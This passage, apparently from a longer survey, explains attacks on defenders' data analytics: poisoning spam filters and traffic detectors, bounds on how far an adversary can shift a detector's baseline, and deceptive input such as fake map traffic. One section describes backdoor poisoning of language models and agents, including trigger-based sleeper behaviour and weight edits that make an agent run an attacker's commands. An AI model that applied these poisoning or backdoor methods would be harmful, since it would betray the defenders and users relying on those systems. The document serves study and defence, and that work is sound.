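# Attacks on a defender's own data analytics: poisoning, deceptive inputs, probing and access to the tools

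## How data-driven defence works and where it can be attacked

Banks, power companies, hospitals and armies collect far more data about their own systems than their staff can read, so they rely on software to pick out the few records that point to an intrusion, fraud, malware or a failing machine. *Analytics* are the models, statistical tests, rules and queries a defender uses to turn this data into judgements. An adversary can try to avoid detection or can attack the analytics themselves. The adversary can corrupt the data they learn from, feed them false data while they are in use, probe them to find their limits, or break into the systems that hold the data and the models.

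Most research on such attacks goes under the name *adversarial machine learning*. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), date early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and the first corruption of training data to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. The problem extends beyond machine learning. Kegelmeyer (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also listed optimisation, graph analysis, signal processing and ordinary statistics among the analytics that need defending. For example, a fixed rule that flags every transfer above a certain sum has no training data to corrupt, but an adversary can still find the sum by trial, stay just below it, or edit the rule.

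### One record's path

A company might monitor its network with an *anomaly detector*, a tool that learns what is normal and raises an alarm at large deviations. At 2:10 a.m., a laptop in the accounts department sends 40 megabytes to a server abroad. A network sensor records the time, the two addresses and the number of bytes. The sensor is a *collection device*, as are log sources, meters, cameras and software agents. The logs and measurements these devices send are called *telemetry*.

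The record goes into a central store. Software then reduces it and thousands of others to *features*, the numbers the detector works on, such as bytes sent per hour or the count of new destinations. The detector compares the laptop's features with the pattern it learned earlier and scores how unusual they are. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears in the security operations centre, the team and systems that watch an organisation's alerts and respond to intrusions. An analyst there either disconnects the laptop or closes the alert as harmless. In some systems that verdict goes back into the store as a label for later training.

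*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) treated this whole chain as open to attack, whereas earlier work had looked at the learning algorithm in isolation. An adversary can manipulate how the defender collects or processes data, corrupt the model, or tamper with the output. In the paper's example of an intrusion detector, the last step is to automatically filter future traffic from the offending address. An adversary's position determines which parts of the chain they can reach.

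| Stage | Outsider | Customer with an account | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection device | Sends traffic that the sensor records | Sends traffic under a trusted identity, possibly for months | Can reconfigure or silence the sensor |
| Storage | No direct reach | Usually sees only the account's own records | Can read, alter or delete records |
| Feature extraction | Influences it only through the traffic sent | Influences it only through the traffic sent | Can read or change the code |
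| Training | Contributes records if the detector learns from live data | Contributes records, and sometimes labels such as fraud reports | Can change data, labels or the model |
| Threshold | May infer it from blocked connections | Sees more refusals and approvals to infer it from | Can read it or move it |
| Alert and decision | Can provoke alerts | Can provoke alerts and dispute decisions | Can suppress or close alerts |

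The columns describe typical positions, and people move between them. An outsider with a stolen staff password is an insider for most purposes. Papernot and colleagues note that, for a network detector, an internal adversary may have the model itself while an eavesdropper has only captured traffic, which makes the insider strictly stronger.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that a detector trained for many organisations at once can adapt faster to new intrusions. But anyone with access to one copy, such as a customer of the security vendor, can test hostile traffic against it and expect the same result wherever the same detector runs.

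### Training, errors and retraining

Barreno and colleagues describe an intrusion detector as a function f that maps each event x to one of two values, normal or intrusion. In *supervised* learning the training data consists of events xᵢ with labels yᵢ that give the right answer for each. The algorithm picks, from a family F of candidate functions, the one with the smallest total error on those examples:

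f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the *loss*, a number that is zero when the prediction matches the label and otherwise measures how bad the mismatch is. An *unsupervised* detector has no labels, so it fits a description of the bulk of the traffic instead. Both kinds of training set a *decision boundary* between the events the detector accepts as normal and those it flags. During *use*, which the literature also calls inference, testing or deployment, the trained detector classifies new events by which side of the boundary they fall on.

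Supervised learning rests on two assumptions, according to Kegelmeyer's *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (2017): the data in use resemble the training data, and the training labels are true. If either is violated, an adversary can exploit the resulting weakness. Practitioners have long worried about the first, because data drift even without an adversary. Kegelmeyer thought the second was less well appreciated. Labels known to be correct are called *ground truth*, and defenders often have less of it than the term suggests.

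Papernot and colleagues describe a further difficulty with the sum in the formula. A learner that minimises total or average error is penalised very little for mistakes on rare kinds of event, so its measured accuracy can be close to perfect while it misjudges most events of those kinds. This may be tolerable for natural data. An adversary, however, can choose to send those rare events, so a low average error on ordinary traffic gives little protection.

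The detector can err in two ways. A *false negative* is a hostile event that it misses, and a *false positive* is a harmless event that raises an alarm. Because hostile events are rare, even a low rate of false positives can burden analysts with far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the network produces a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and the detector catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless events. Analysts then receive about a thousand false alarms and nine real ones. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of false alarms but usually causes more misses. Vassilev and colleagues note that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both errors, and that trying to achieve both leaves models more open to attack. An adversary can try to increase either error, by getting more hostile events past the detector or by overwhelming analysts with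 false alarms.

Many detectors also retrain, because normal traffic changes as staff come and go and software is replaced. Without retraining, they gradually become less accurate. But when a detector retrains on live data, anyone who sends traffic, including an attacker, supplies part of its training set.

A toy case makes the mechanism plain. Let the detector's idea of normal be nothing more than the average outbound traffic per machine, m, and let an adversary supply a share c of the records, all with the value a. The share c is the *contamination fraction*. After retraining the average becomes

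m′ = (1 − c)m + ca

With m at 100 megabytes a day, c at 5% and a at 180, the new average is 104. If the threshold is a fixed distance above the average, it also rises by 4 without any component failing, and the next round starts from these higher values.

Real detectors are more complicated, but any online learner (one that trains continuously) has the same weakness: its predictions change over time, and an adversary can try to shape that change. Barreno and colleagues add that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. The toy case suggests why, since a new backup schedule could also move an average by 4%. They also describe a trade-off in which relying more on prior knowledge makes a learner harder for an adversary to influence but less able to adapt to legitimate change.

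### Names for the attacks

Barreno and colleagues use *intrusion* to mean an action against a computer system and *attack* to mean an action against the learner that guards it, though security writers tend to use the two words interchangeably. They sorted attacks along three axes.

Attacks differ in their influence on training, the harm they do and their specificity. A *causative* attack alters training through control over some of the training data, whereas an *exploratory* attack targets the trained detector without changing its training, for instance by probing it. An *integrity* attack makes the detector pass hostile events as normal. An *availability* attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the detector becomes useless, and an administrator may switch it off. Specificity is a continuum that runs from an adversary who must get one particular exploit past the detector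 to an adversary who would accept any exploit.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added a third harm, *privacy*, where the adversary uses the learner's responses to infer confidential information that went into it. They illustrated the scheme with experiments on a spam filter and on a detector of abnormal network traffic. They also wrote the contest down as a game, which makes the influence axis exact:

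1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, perhaps knowing H, chooses two procedures for corrupting data, A(train) and A(eval).
3. H learns f from training data that A(train) has contaminated.
4. The defender applies f to new data that A(eval) has contaminated.

Unlike an exploratory attacker, a causative attacker has an A(train) and may coordinate it with A(eval). The order of moves also matters, because the defender commits first. This fits Barreno and colleagues' view that a defender should assume the learning algorithm is common knowledge, as is standard practice in security.

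*A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2018) uses plainer terms for an adversary's three possible goals. An adversary can *subvert* a model by adjusting its training data to undermine it, *evade* it by adjusting the test data to avoid correct classification, or *reveal* it by getting more information out of it than its owner intended. The 2023 talk added "apply", for hostile uses of machine learning such as deepfakes, and "other". Deepfakes do not in themselves attack a defender's analytics, but they can become false input to those analytics.

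A year before the three verbs, Kegelmeyer had classified attacks differently, and one distinction from that scheme is worth keeping. A "quality" attack makes a useful tool look bad on the defender's own tests, so that the defender stops using it or wastes time on it, while a "confidence" attack makes a ruined tool look good. Both target the defender's opinion of the tool, which the other schemes leave out.

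NIST's report comes closest to an official vocabulary, and the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues was still current in December 2026. It sorts attacks on predictive systems, which classify or score, by when they happen, what they damage, and what the attacker knows and can do. *Poisoning* happens during training, while *evasion* and attacks that extract information happen after deployment. The harms are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise.

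Barreno and colleagues used "availability" for attacks that cause large numbers of misclassifications. The NIST report uses it to mean timely and reliable access to the service, so an attack that only slows a model down also counts as an availability attack.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control over training data, the model, test data or source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit" that marks whether the attacker can set the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* (everything about the system) through *gray-box* to *black-box* (little or nothing about the internals, with at most the ability to query the model). Vassilev and colleagues exclude attacks on the platforms that host a model, leaving them to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. That boundary is sensible for studying algorithms, but a defender has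 to consider platform attacks too, because an intruder with access to the analyst's console does not need to fool the model.

### The four routes and their borders

Four terms describe these attacks from the defender's side. *Poisoning* is changing what analytics learn by corrupting the data, labels or model they are built from. *Deceptive input* is data made to mislead analytics in use, without changing what they have learned, and it usually enters through the collection devices. *Probing* is sending inputs and watching the response to learn how the analytics decide. *Access* is getting into the *analytic facilities*, meaning the databases, training pipelines, consoles, models and analysts' accounts that the defender uses to store and examine collected data.

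| Route | Barreno and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Kegelmeyer | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Causative | Subvert | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| Deceptive input | Exploratory | Evade | Evasion |
| Probing | Exploratory, with privacy as one possible harm | Reveal | Query access, used for model extraction, other privacy attacks and black-box evasion |
| Access | No separate term | No separate term | Model control and source code control; the hosting platform is out of scope |

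The older term "exploratory" covers both probing for a blind spot and exploiting it with a deceptive input. Separating the two is useful because they leave different traces. Probing tends to take many inputs, while exploiting a blind spot may take only one.

An attack can be both deceptive input and poisoning. Suppose an adversary's false record misleads the detector today, and the defender then includes that record in tomorrow's training data. The two effects can be distinguished by what repairs them. If the defender withdraws the false record, runs today's decision again and gets the right answer, the input caused the error. If the detector goes on to misjudge honest data because of what it learned from the record, the defender has to retrain it without that record. Some attacks require both deceptive input and poisoning by design. In *backdoor* poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern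 in the training data and later presents the same pattern to the trained detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input in use.

The other awkward case is the intruder who merely hides. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do. The catalogue used to group hiding and sabotage under one tactic, Defense Evasion. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, split that tactic in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE defines *Stealth* as concealing actions and making them appear normal. *Defense Impairment* means directly interfering with defensive systems so that defenders, in MITRE's words, "can't see or trust what's happening". Under this tactic, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, includes disabled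 sensors, disrupted log forwarding and disrupted event aggregation.

The split is useful but does not quite match the four routes. An intruder who takes a path with no sensor on it leaves no record, but the analytics still give the correct result for the data they have, so this is not an attack on them. Disabling a sensor or cutting the log stream, however, means taking control of the defender's own machinery, so it belongs under access to the tools.

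An intruder who shapes traffic so that the detector will score it as normal falls in between. ATT&CK's definition of Stealth covers this, but it is also deceptive input, because the intruder made the data to obtain a wrong judgement. Intent is hard to infer from a log. A theft may be slow because the thief knows about the detector or because the connection was poor, so some cases will stay doubtful.

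### Sandia and the five-part description of an adversary

Kegelmeyer led a research project called *Counter-adversarial data analytics* at Sandia, a laboratory that works for the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration. The project started in April 2013 with 1.25 million dollars of internal research funds over a year and a half, and staff from two sites and five divisions. In *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)*, Kegelmeyer (2014) justified the project on the grounds that Sandia frequently has to depend on data over which its adversaries have extensive influence, and cannot prevent this. The project therefore looked for general and quantifiable principles of defence, and for methods that people could use in practice.

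Kegelmeyer also had a personal reason. In 2013, after decades of building machine learning models and constantly breaking them, Kegelmeyer "decided to formalize the study of my mistakes".

The project applied vulnerability assessment, the practice of attacking one's own hardware or software to find its faults, to the algorithm. Kegelmeyer's *Adversarial Label Tampering in Machine Learning* describes the core idea as measuring, and perhaps countering, the effects of an adversary who knows exactly which analysis method is in use and adapts to it. The first experiments tampered with training labels. A follow-on project, listed in Kegelmeyer's *Machine Learning at Sandia* (2017), used machine learning to detect attacks on graph analyses such as sorting a network's members into communities.

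After ten years of this work, Kegelmeyer was impatient with much of the published research. In the 2023 talk, he demands that research on any attack describe a specific adversary, including at least the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. Two worked examples show what the list is for.

Most early research on evasion assumed an adversary who wanted to make an image classifier err. The adversary knew every internal parameter of the model, could run it freely and could alter any pixel by any amount, as long as a person would not notice the change. The strategy was to calculate the smallest change that would cause an error. Kegelmeyer called this scenario unrealistic.

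The second example, published by Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues in 2019, is an attack on hospital scans. The adversary's goal was to have a particular patient misdiagnosed with lung cancer, and the strategy was to insert a convincing false tumour into that patient's scan. This required expert knowledge of what normal and cancerous scans look like, and malware planted inside the hospital to intercept images. Kegelmeyer counts this attack as proven realistic. The requirements are demanding, but a defender can investigate each of them by examining how images travel through the hospital and who could get at them on the way.

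The same discipline helps with the network detector, because "an adversary could poison the model" is too vague to test. Suppose instead that the adversary wants one large transfer to pass unnoticed, knows the product but not the threshold, controls three of the company's 2,000 machines, would lose that access if an analyst looked closely, and plans to shift the detector's baseline beforehand. If all machines produce similar amounts of data, the defender can calculate that the contamination fraction is 0.15%, then ask whether so small a share can shift the baseline far enough before someone notices. Kegelmeyer suggests spending 1% of a project's initial budget on writing such a description.

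Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box analysis as a way to test a system against the worst case and evaluate proposed defences, though they regard black-box attacks as the most practical. A defence that holds against an adversary who knows everything about the system should also hold against one who has the same powers but knows less. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but not whether anyone outside the laboratory has the knowledge and access to exploit it.

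## Poisoning the data that analytics learn from

Poisoning can hide a later attack or make a detector useless through false alarms. Researchers did both to early programs that wrote signatures for computer worms. Huang and colleagues describe how Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, which built a signature from the features that samples of a worm shared. They put irrelevant features into the samples, so Polygraph included those features in the signature and missed later copies of the worm that lacked them. Chung and Mok attacked a similar program, Autograph. They made a machine look infected and had it send traffic that resembled ordinary requests, so Autograph wrote rules that blocked legitimate users.

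The easiest way to poison a detector is to add records. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compare this to having "append" permission without "write" permission, because the adversary can send the system new data but cannot change stored data. Altering labels requires more access, such as an analyst's account or a feedback channel that nobody checks. Altering the model requires access to the defender's systems or the model supplier's. Most experiments have studied attacks that add records.

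### Making a spam filter useless

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2010. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, tested how much hostile mail it would take to ruin it. The filter sorts messages into spam, legitimate and unsure, and it learns from the user's past mail how strongly each word points to spam. If a word appears in n(s) of N(s) spam messages and in n(h) of N(h) legitimate ones, its raw score is

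P = (n(s)/N(s)) / (n(s)/N(s) + n(h)/N(h))

A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards 0.5, because one or two appearances are weak evidence. With the default settings, a word with raw score P that has appeared in n messages has a final score of (0.5 + nP)/(1 + n). To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words.

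In Nelson's main attack, the adversary sends mail containing a very large number of ordinary words. The user marks it as spam, and the filter learns to associate all of those words with spam. Careful labelling does not prevent this, because the attack relies on correct labels.

Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, although each of them is also less likely to appear in the user's future mail. For example, in a mailbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a surname that appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0.05. After 101 hostile messages that include the surname, its score is 0.90, so a name that used to be evidence that a message was legitimate is now strong evidence that it is spam. If the same 101 messages also include a common word, previously found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, that word's score only moves from 0.33 to 0.35.

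Nelson ran the experiment on a public collection of 92,189 messages built around the email of the energy company Enron. The filter first trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and then retrained with hostile messages added. When 101 hostile messages, 1% of the training set, each contained every possible word, the filter misclassified 96% of legitimate mail. No real message could contain every possible word, so Nelson also tried practical word lists. The filter misclassified 37% of legitimate mail with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, 19% with the 25,000 most common, and 18% with an English dictionary.

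Nelson also broke down the losses for smaller mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is only about ten hostile messages:

| Content of the hostile messages | Legitimate mail delivered | Marked unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Common Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

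Few people would keep a filter that diverts a third of their real mail. However, the 1% figure understates the adversary's share of the training data, because the hostile messages were very long. When hostile messages made up 2% of the total, those built from the English dictionary contained seven times as many words as the entire original training set. Limiting message length would help, but Nelson warned that an adversary could respond by sending more and shorter messages.

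A second attack targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The adversary guesses some of the words that will appear in it and sends junk mail containing them. With 1% contamination of the smaller mailboxes, the filter diverted 22% of the targeted messages when the adversary had guessed a tenth of the words, 70% at three tenths and 94% at half. This attack is harder to notice because the rest of the user's mail still arrives. Nelson's screening test for harmful training messages caught all the broad attacks but missed most of the targeted ones.

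Attackers can also poison SpamBayes to let spam through. For this to work, the user must accept some hostile messages as legitimate. These messages contain no advertising, but their headers, the technical lines that record a message's origin and format, resemble those of the spammer's later mail. At 1% contamination, the share of the later spam that escaped the spam folder rose from about 10% to more than 80%. Nelson considered this scenario less compelling because it depends on users being fooled or failing to correct the filter's mistakes.

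All of these results are for a filter that one person trains on one mailbox. An attacker can easily send a hundred messages, but supplying 1% of a large email provider's training data would be far harder. Other filters used the same learning method, including the one in Mozilla's Thunderbird, but Nelson expected less damage in filters such as SpamAssassin, which combine learned scores with many hand-written rules.

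### Hiding an attack in network traffic

In 2009, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues published the second founding experiment, which had the opposite aim. They poisoned a detector that watches a backbone network for sudden surges of traffic, so that it would miss a later denial-of-service attack, which floods its victim with traffic.

Their test data came from Abilene, a research network in the United States with 12 nodes joined by 15 links. Traffic can enter and leave at any node, which gives 144 possible flows. The operator wants to know the volume of every flow but can easily measure only the total on each link, which combines many flows. Lakhina and colleagues had found a way around this in 2004. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few shared patterns, four in Abilene's case, account for most of the variation.

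The detector finds these patterns with *principal component analysis* (PCA). This method treats each set of link measurements as a point in space and looks for the direction in which the points vary most, then for the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions together form the detector's model of normal traffic. For a new measurement x, it subtracts the average ĉ, removes the part that the normal directions can explain, and checks the size of the remainder:

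raise an alarm if ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − ĉ)‖² > Q

The columns of V are the normal directions, I is the identity matrix and Q is the alarm threshold. A flood along one flow raises the volume on every link it crosses. If that combination of links does not fit any normal pattern, most of the flood ends up in the remainder and sets off the alarm.

PCA is vulnerable because it treats variation as a sign of what is normal. Nelson explains that an adversary can send extra traffic, known as *chaff*, along the flow they plan to attack, so that its volume fluctuates more. At the next retraining, one of the normal directions tilts towards that flow. The detector then counts part of a flood as normal variation, and the remainder shrinks. A flood at right angles to every normal direction is left entirely in the remainder. At an angle of 30 degrees, only half is left and the squared quantity in the formula falls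 to a quarter, so the adversary could send a flood twice as large for the same value.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared adversaries with different amounts of information. The weakest knew nothing about the traffic and added chaff at random. A better-informed adversary could see the volume on the link where the chaff entered and used it to time the chaff. The strongest knew all traffic on the network, including future traffic, which is impossible but gives an idea of the worst case. An approximate analysis indicated that even this adversary should add chaff only along the flow they intend to attack. With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector performed little better than random guessing.

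The one-off attacks did all their damage in a single week, the detector's retraining interval. The team also tested gradual poisoning, called the "boiling frog" attack, in which the adversary starts with a little chaff and multiplies the amount by a fixed factor every week. Before each retraining, the previous week's detector removes whatever it flags as abnormal, so a sudden large addition may never enter the training data. Most of a small addition gets through and makes the detector slightly more tolerant of the next one.

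The experiment used weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the proportion of missed floods rose significantly within a few weeks, while the slower schedules took many weeks to reach the same level. Gradual poisoning could eventually make the detector miss as many floods as the one-off attacks did, with weekly increases in traffic that were almost unnoticeable. Because the increases compound, chaff that grows by 5% a week reaches 2.7 times its original volume after 20 weeks, and chaff that grows by 15% reaches 16 times. Comparing current traffic with traffic from several months earlier might therefore reveal a change that a week-to-week comparison would miss.

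The team's replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, still uses normal directions but measures variation differently. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which squares each point's distance from the average, so a few extreme points can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the points from their median. If an adversary changes the last of the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 to 100, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from 1.1 to 40, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also replaces the average with a kind of median and sets its alarm threshold with a formula that better fits the remainders seen in practice.

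On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original. With 10% chaff, the original's trade-off between catching floods and raising false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's became only slightly worse. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all of the 144 flows better than the original did, and it rejected more of the poisoned data during gradual attacks. Some poison still got through, and the directions it learned as normal tilted slightly towards the target.

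These results are strong, but they come from one detector on one academic network. Rubinstein and colleagues mostly assumed that chaff entered at a single node, and that the adversary could not remove existing traffic or falsify the link measurements. An adversary with several entry points should be able to do more damage, as Nelson acknowledged.

### How far an adversary can move an average

Experiments like these show that particular attacks work, but a defender also needs to know whether a cleverer attack would do better. Kloft and Laskov answered this question with a proof for one simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and flags any new point more than a distance r from c, the average of the points it has accepted. It updates c as new points arrive. An adversary who wants it to accept a point outside this radius must first move c towards that point.

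Kloft and Laskov assume that the adversary knows the algorithm and its current state, since anyone who can observe similar traffic can estimate both. The detector rejects any point farther than r from its current centre, so the adversary's best choice is a point at distance r from the centre, in the direction of the planned attack.

Suppose first that the detector keeps all past data and starts with n points. The first hostile point can move the centre by about r/n. With every point that arrives, the average rests on more data and each new point has less influence. If the adversary supplies all of the new data, the total displacement D after i hostile points, measured in radii, satisfies

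D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 stored points, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,700 hostile points. Moving it by two radii takes almost 6,400, because the number needed grows exponentially with distance. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had proved a version of this result in 2006, and it seemed to be good news for defenders.

However, a detector with unlimited memory also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change. Most practical systems instead keep a fixed number of recent points. Each hostile point then moves the centre by the same r/n, however long the attack has lasted, and the displacement becomes D = i/n.

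| Displacement in radii | Hostile points needed if the detector keeps everything | Hostile points needed with a fixed memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov also checked whether it matters which old point the detector discards. Removing the oldest point or a random one gives the same linear growth in displacement. In simulations, displacement also grew linearly when the detector discarded the stored point most similar to the new arrival, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions. Kloft and Laskov had expected this rule to do better because it keeps the remaining data diverse.

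The first row of the table is the realistic one. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on 2,950 real web requests recorded at a German research institute and on attacks from 20 classes generated with a penetration-testing tool. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that distance the exponential curve has barely begun to rise, so unlimited memory would have added little protection. When the detector had a fixed memory and the adversary fully controlled the incoming data, the adversary never had to overwrite more than 35% of the original points.

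A limit on the adversary's share of the data helps much more. If hostile points make up a fraction ν of the new data, the expected displacement can never exceed

D = ν/(1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. The reason is that honest points keep pulling the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. At displacement D, the hostile push is proportional to ν and the honest pull to (1 − ν)D. The centre stops where the two are equal. With 5% of the data, an adversary can hold it 0.053 radii from its starting point, and moving it by a whole radius would require half of all the data.

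This also shows what happens to the toy detector in the previous section, where 5% of the records raised the average from 100 to 104 megabytes. If the honest machines continue to average 100 megabytes and the hostile ones always report 80 more than the current average, the average levels off at about 104.2. For the company with three hostile machines out of 2,000, the same model gives a maximum displacement of 0.15% of the radius, which is too little for any of the 20 web attacks.

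So far the calculation assumes that the detector always accepts honest points. In reality, some of them would fall outside the radius as the centre moved, and they would then stop pulling it back. They would also set off false alarms, which gives the defender a way to notice. Kloft and Laskov add a rule that stops the updates and restores a safe earlier version if the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes

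D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When ν is 5% and α is 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. The rule requires a reliable estimate of the false positive rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for perhaps a day before training on it.

For the 20 classes of web attack, the adversary would have needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. A simulation of one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, so the theory was quite accurate. Supplying 5% of the traffic would take a lot of requests on a popular website, but a small company's server may receive so few that one computer could supply that share. The proof also covers only this type of detector, and not SpamBayes, where a 1% share of the messages was enough to do serious damage.

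### Industrial plants and connected devices

Detectors in factories and utilities learn from sensor readings, so a poisoner starts from different data. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai studied poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), using neural networks that learn to reproduce normal sensor signals and raise an alarm when they reproduce new ones badly. Such detectors often retrain on data from the running plant.

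The adversary in this study controls some of the sensors and reports false readings during the retraining period. One of the study's two methods moved the readings step by step from normal behaviour towards the planned attack, much like the gradual poisoning of the traffic detector. Both methods produced detectors that missed the later attack, on synthetic signals and on data from a real testbed. In later work on a simulated chemical plant, the group emphasised that a process under active control is much harder to poison. The controllers may react to a false reading, so the adversary also has to cope with the resulting changes.

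The web and traffic experiments all added or changed records. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, also altered labels. They trained four common types of classifier on each of three public datasets of traffic from connected devices, such as cameras and industrial sensors. The classifiers were random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees; logistic regression, which draws a single linear boundary; and a deep neural network.

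Changing the labels did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, while the tree-based classifiers lost less. Records with extreme values did harm mainly on one dataset, CICIoT2023, as did hostile records altered to look like normal traffic. Artificial outliers without a particular target had milder effects.

It makes sense that wrong labels do more damage than odd values. An extreme record may sit far from the boundary between normal and hostile traffic, whereas a wrong label on a typical record trains the classifier to move that boundary. But Wulnye and colleagues do not state what share of the labels they changed, so the 40% is not comparable with the SpamBayes results, and a defender cannot use it to work out how many wrong labels would be dangerous.

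The accuracy figures may also hide damage to rare classes, which is the problem with average error that Papernot and colleagues described. On CICIoT2023, the random forest was 99.3% accurate before any poisoning, but its F1 score was only 74%. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the classifier finds. The gap suggests that the classifier was already doing badly on some of the rarer classes.

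### Language models and published training material

Defenders have begun to use large language models to summarise alerts and read logs. These models are trained mostly on text that their developers collected from the internet, so an attacker can poison a model long before a company connects it to its own telemetry. For years it seemed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

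In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using proportionally more text for larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size tested, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

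Kloft and Laskov found instead that the adversary's share of the data matters. The results probably differ because honest data counteracts one attack more than the other. Honest points continually pull a moving average back, but a backdoor depends on a trigger phrase that hardly ever occurs in honest text, so clean data does little to correct what the model learns about it. Similarly, in SpamBayes, the score of a word that appears only in hostile messages depends on the number of those messages, regardless of the mailbox's size.

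In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, a deliberately narrow behaviour that is easy to measure but of limited use to most adversaries. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, including for a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. They left open whether a near-constant number of poisoned samples would also be enough for much larger models, or for planting more complex behaviour during the initial training. For a security tool, the worrying case would be a model that labels an intrusion harmless whenever a certain phrase appears in the log, and the gibberish experiments did not test anything so specific.

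A backdoor of this kind is hard to find by testing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Further training may not help either. In earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that the researchers had planted.

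Few companies train a language model from scratch. They usually adapt a published model, often with published data, and an adversary can poison both. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned *checkpoints* (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, to run an attacker's code. An agent that investigates alerts may also have permission to run commands, so poisoning it could let an adversary run code as well as avoid detection.

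An adversary who can alter a checkpoint may not need any training data. In the same week of November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a neural network, could plant a hidden behaviour in a capable agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining and makes the agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen it used outside the laboratory.

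Although the edits are small, Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could detect them by looking for anomalies in the model's weights, the parameters that connect its neurons. A company that downloads a checkpoint can inspect its weights this way, but a company that uses a model only through a vendor's online service has to rely on the vendor to do so.

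## Deceptive data fed to collection devices

An adversary can also mislead analytics whose training data and model are sound. In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 smartphones through Berlin. Google Maps showed a traffic jam along his route. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's page on the work's prize, *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*, the cart could turn a street on the map from green to red, and navigation software would then send real cars another way.

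Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). The map showed a huge traffic jam where he stood, although there were no cars nearby, only a dense crowd on foot. He spent more than a year borrowing and renting phones, each with its own SIM card and Google account, and put them all in navigation mode. Other people later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

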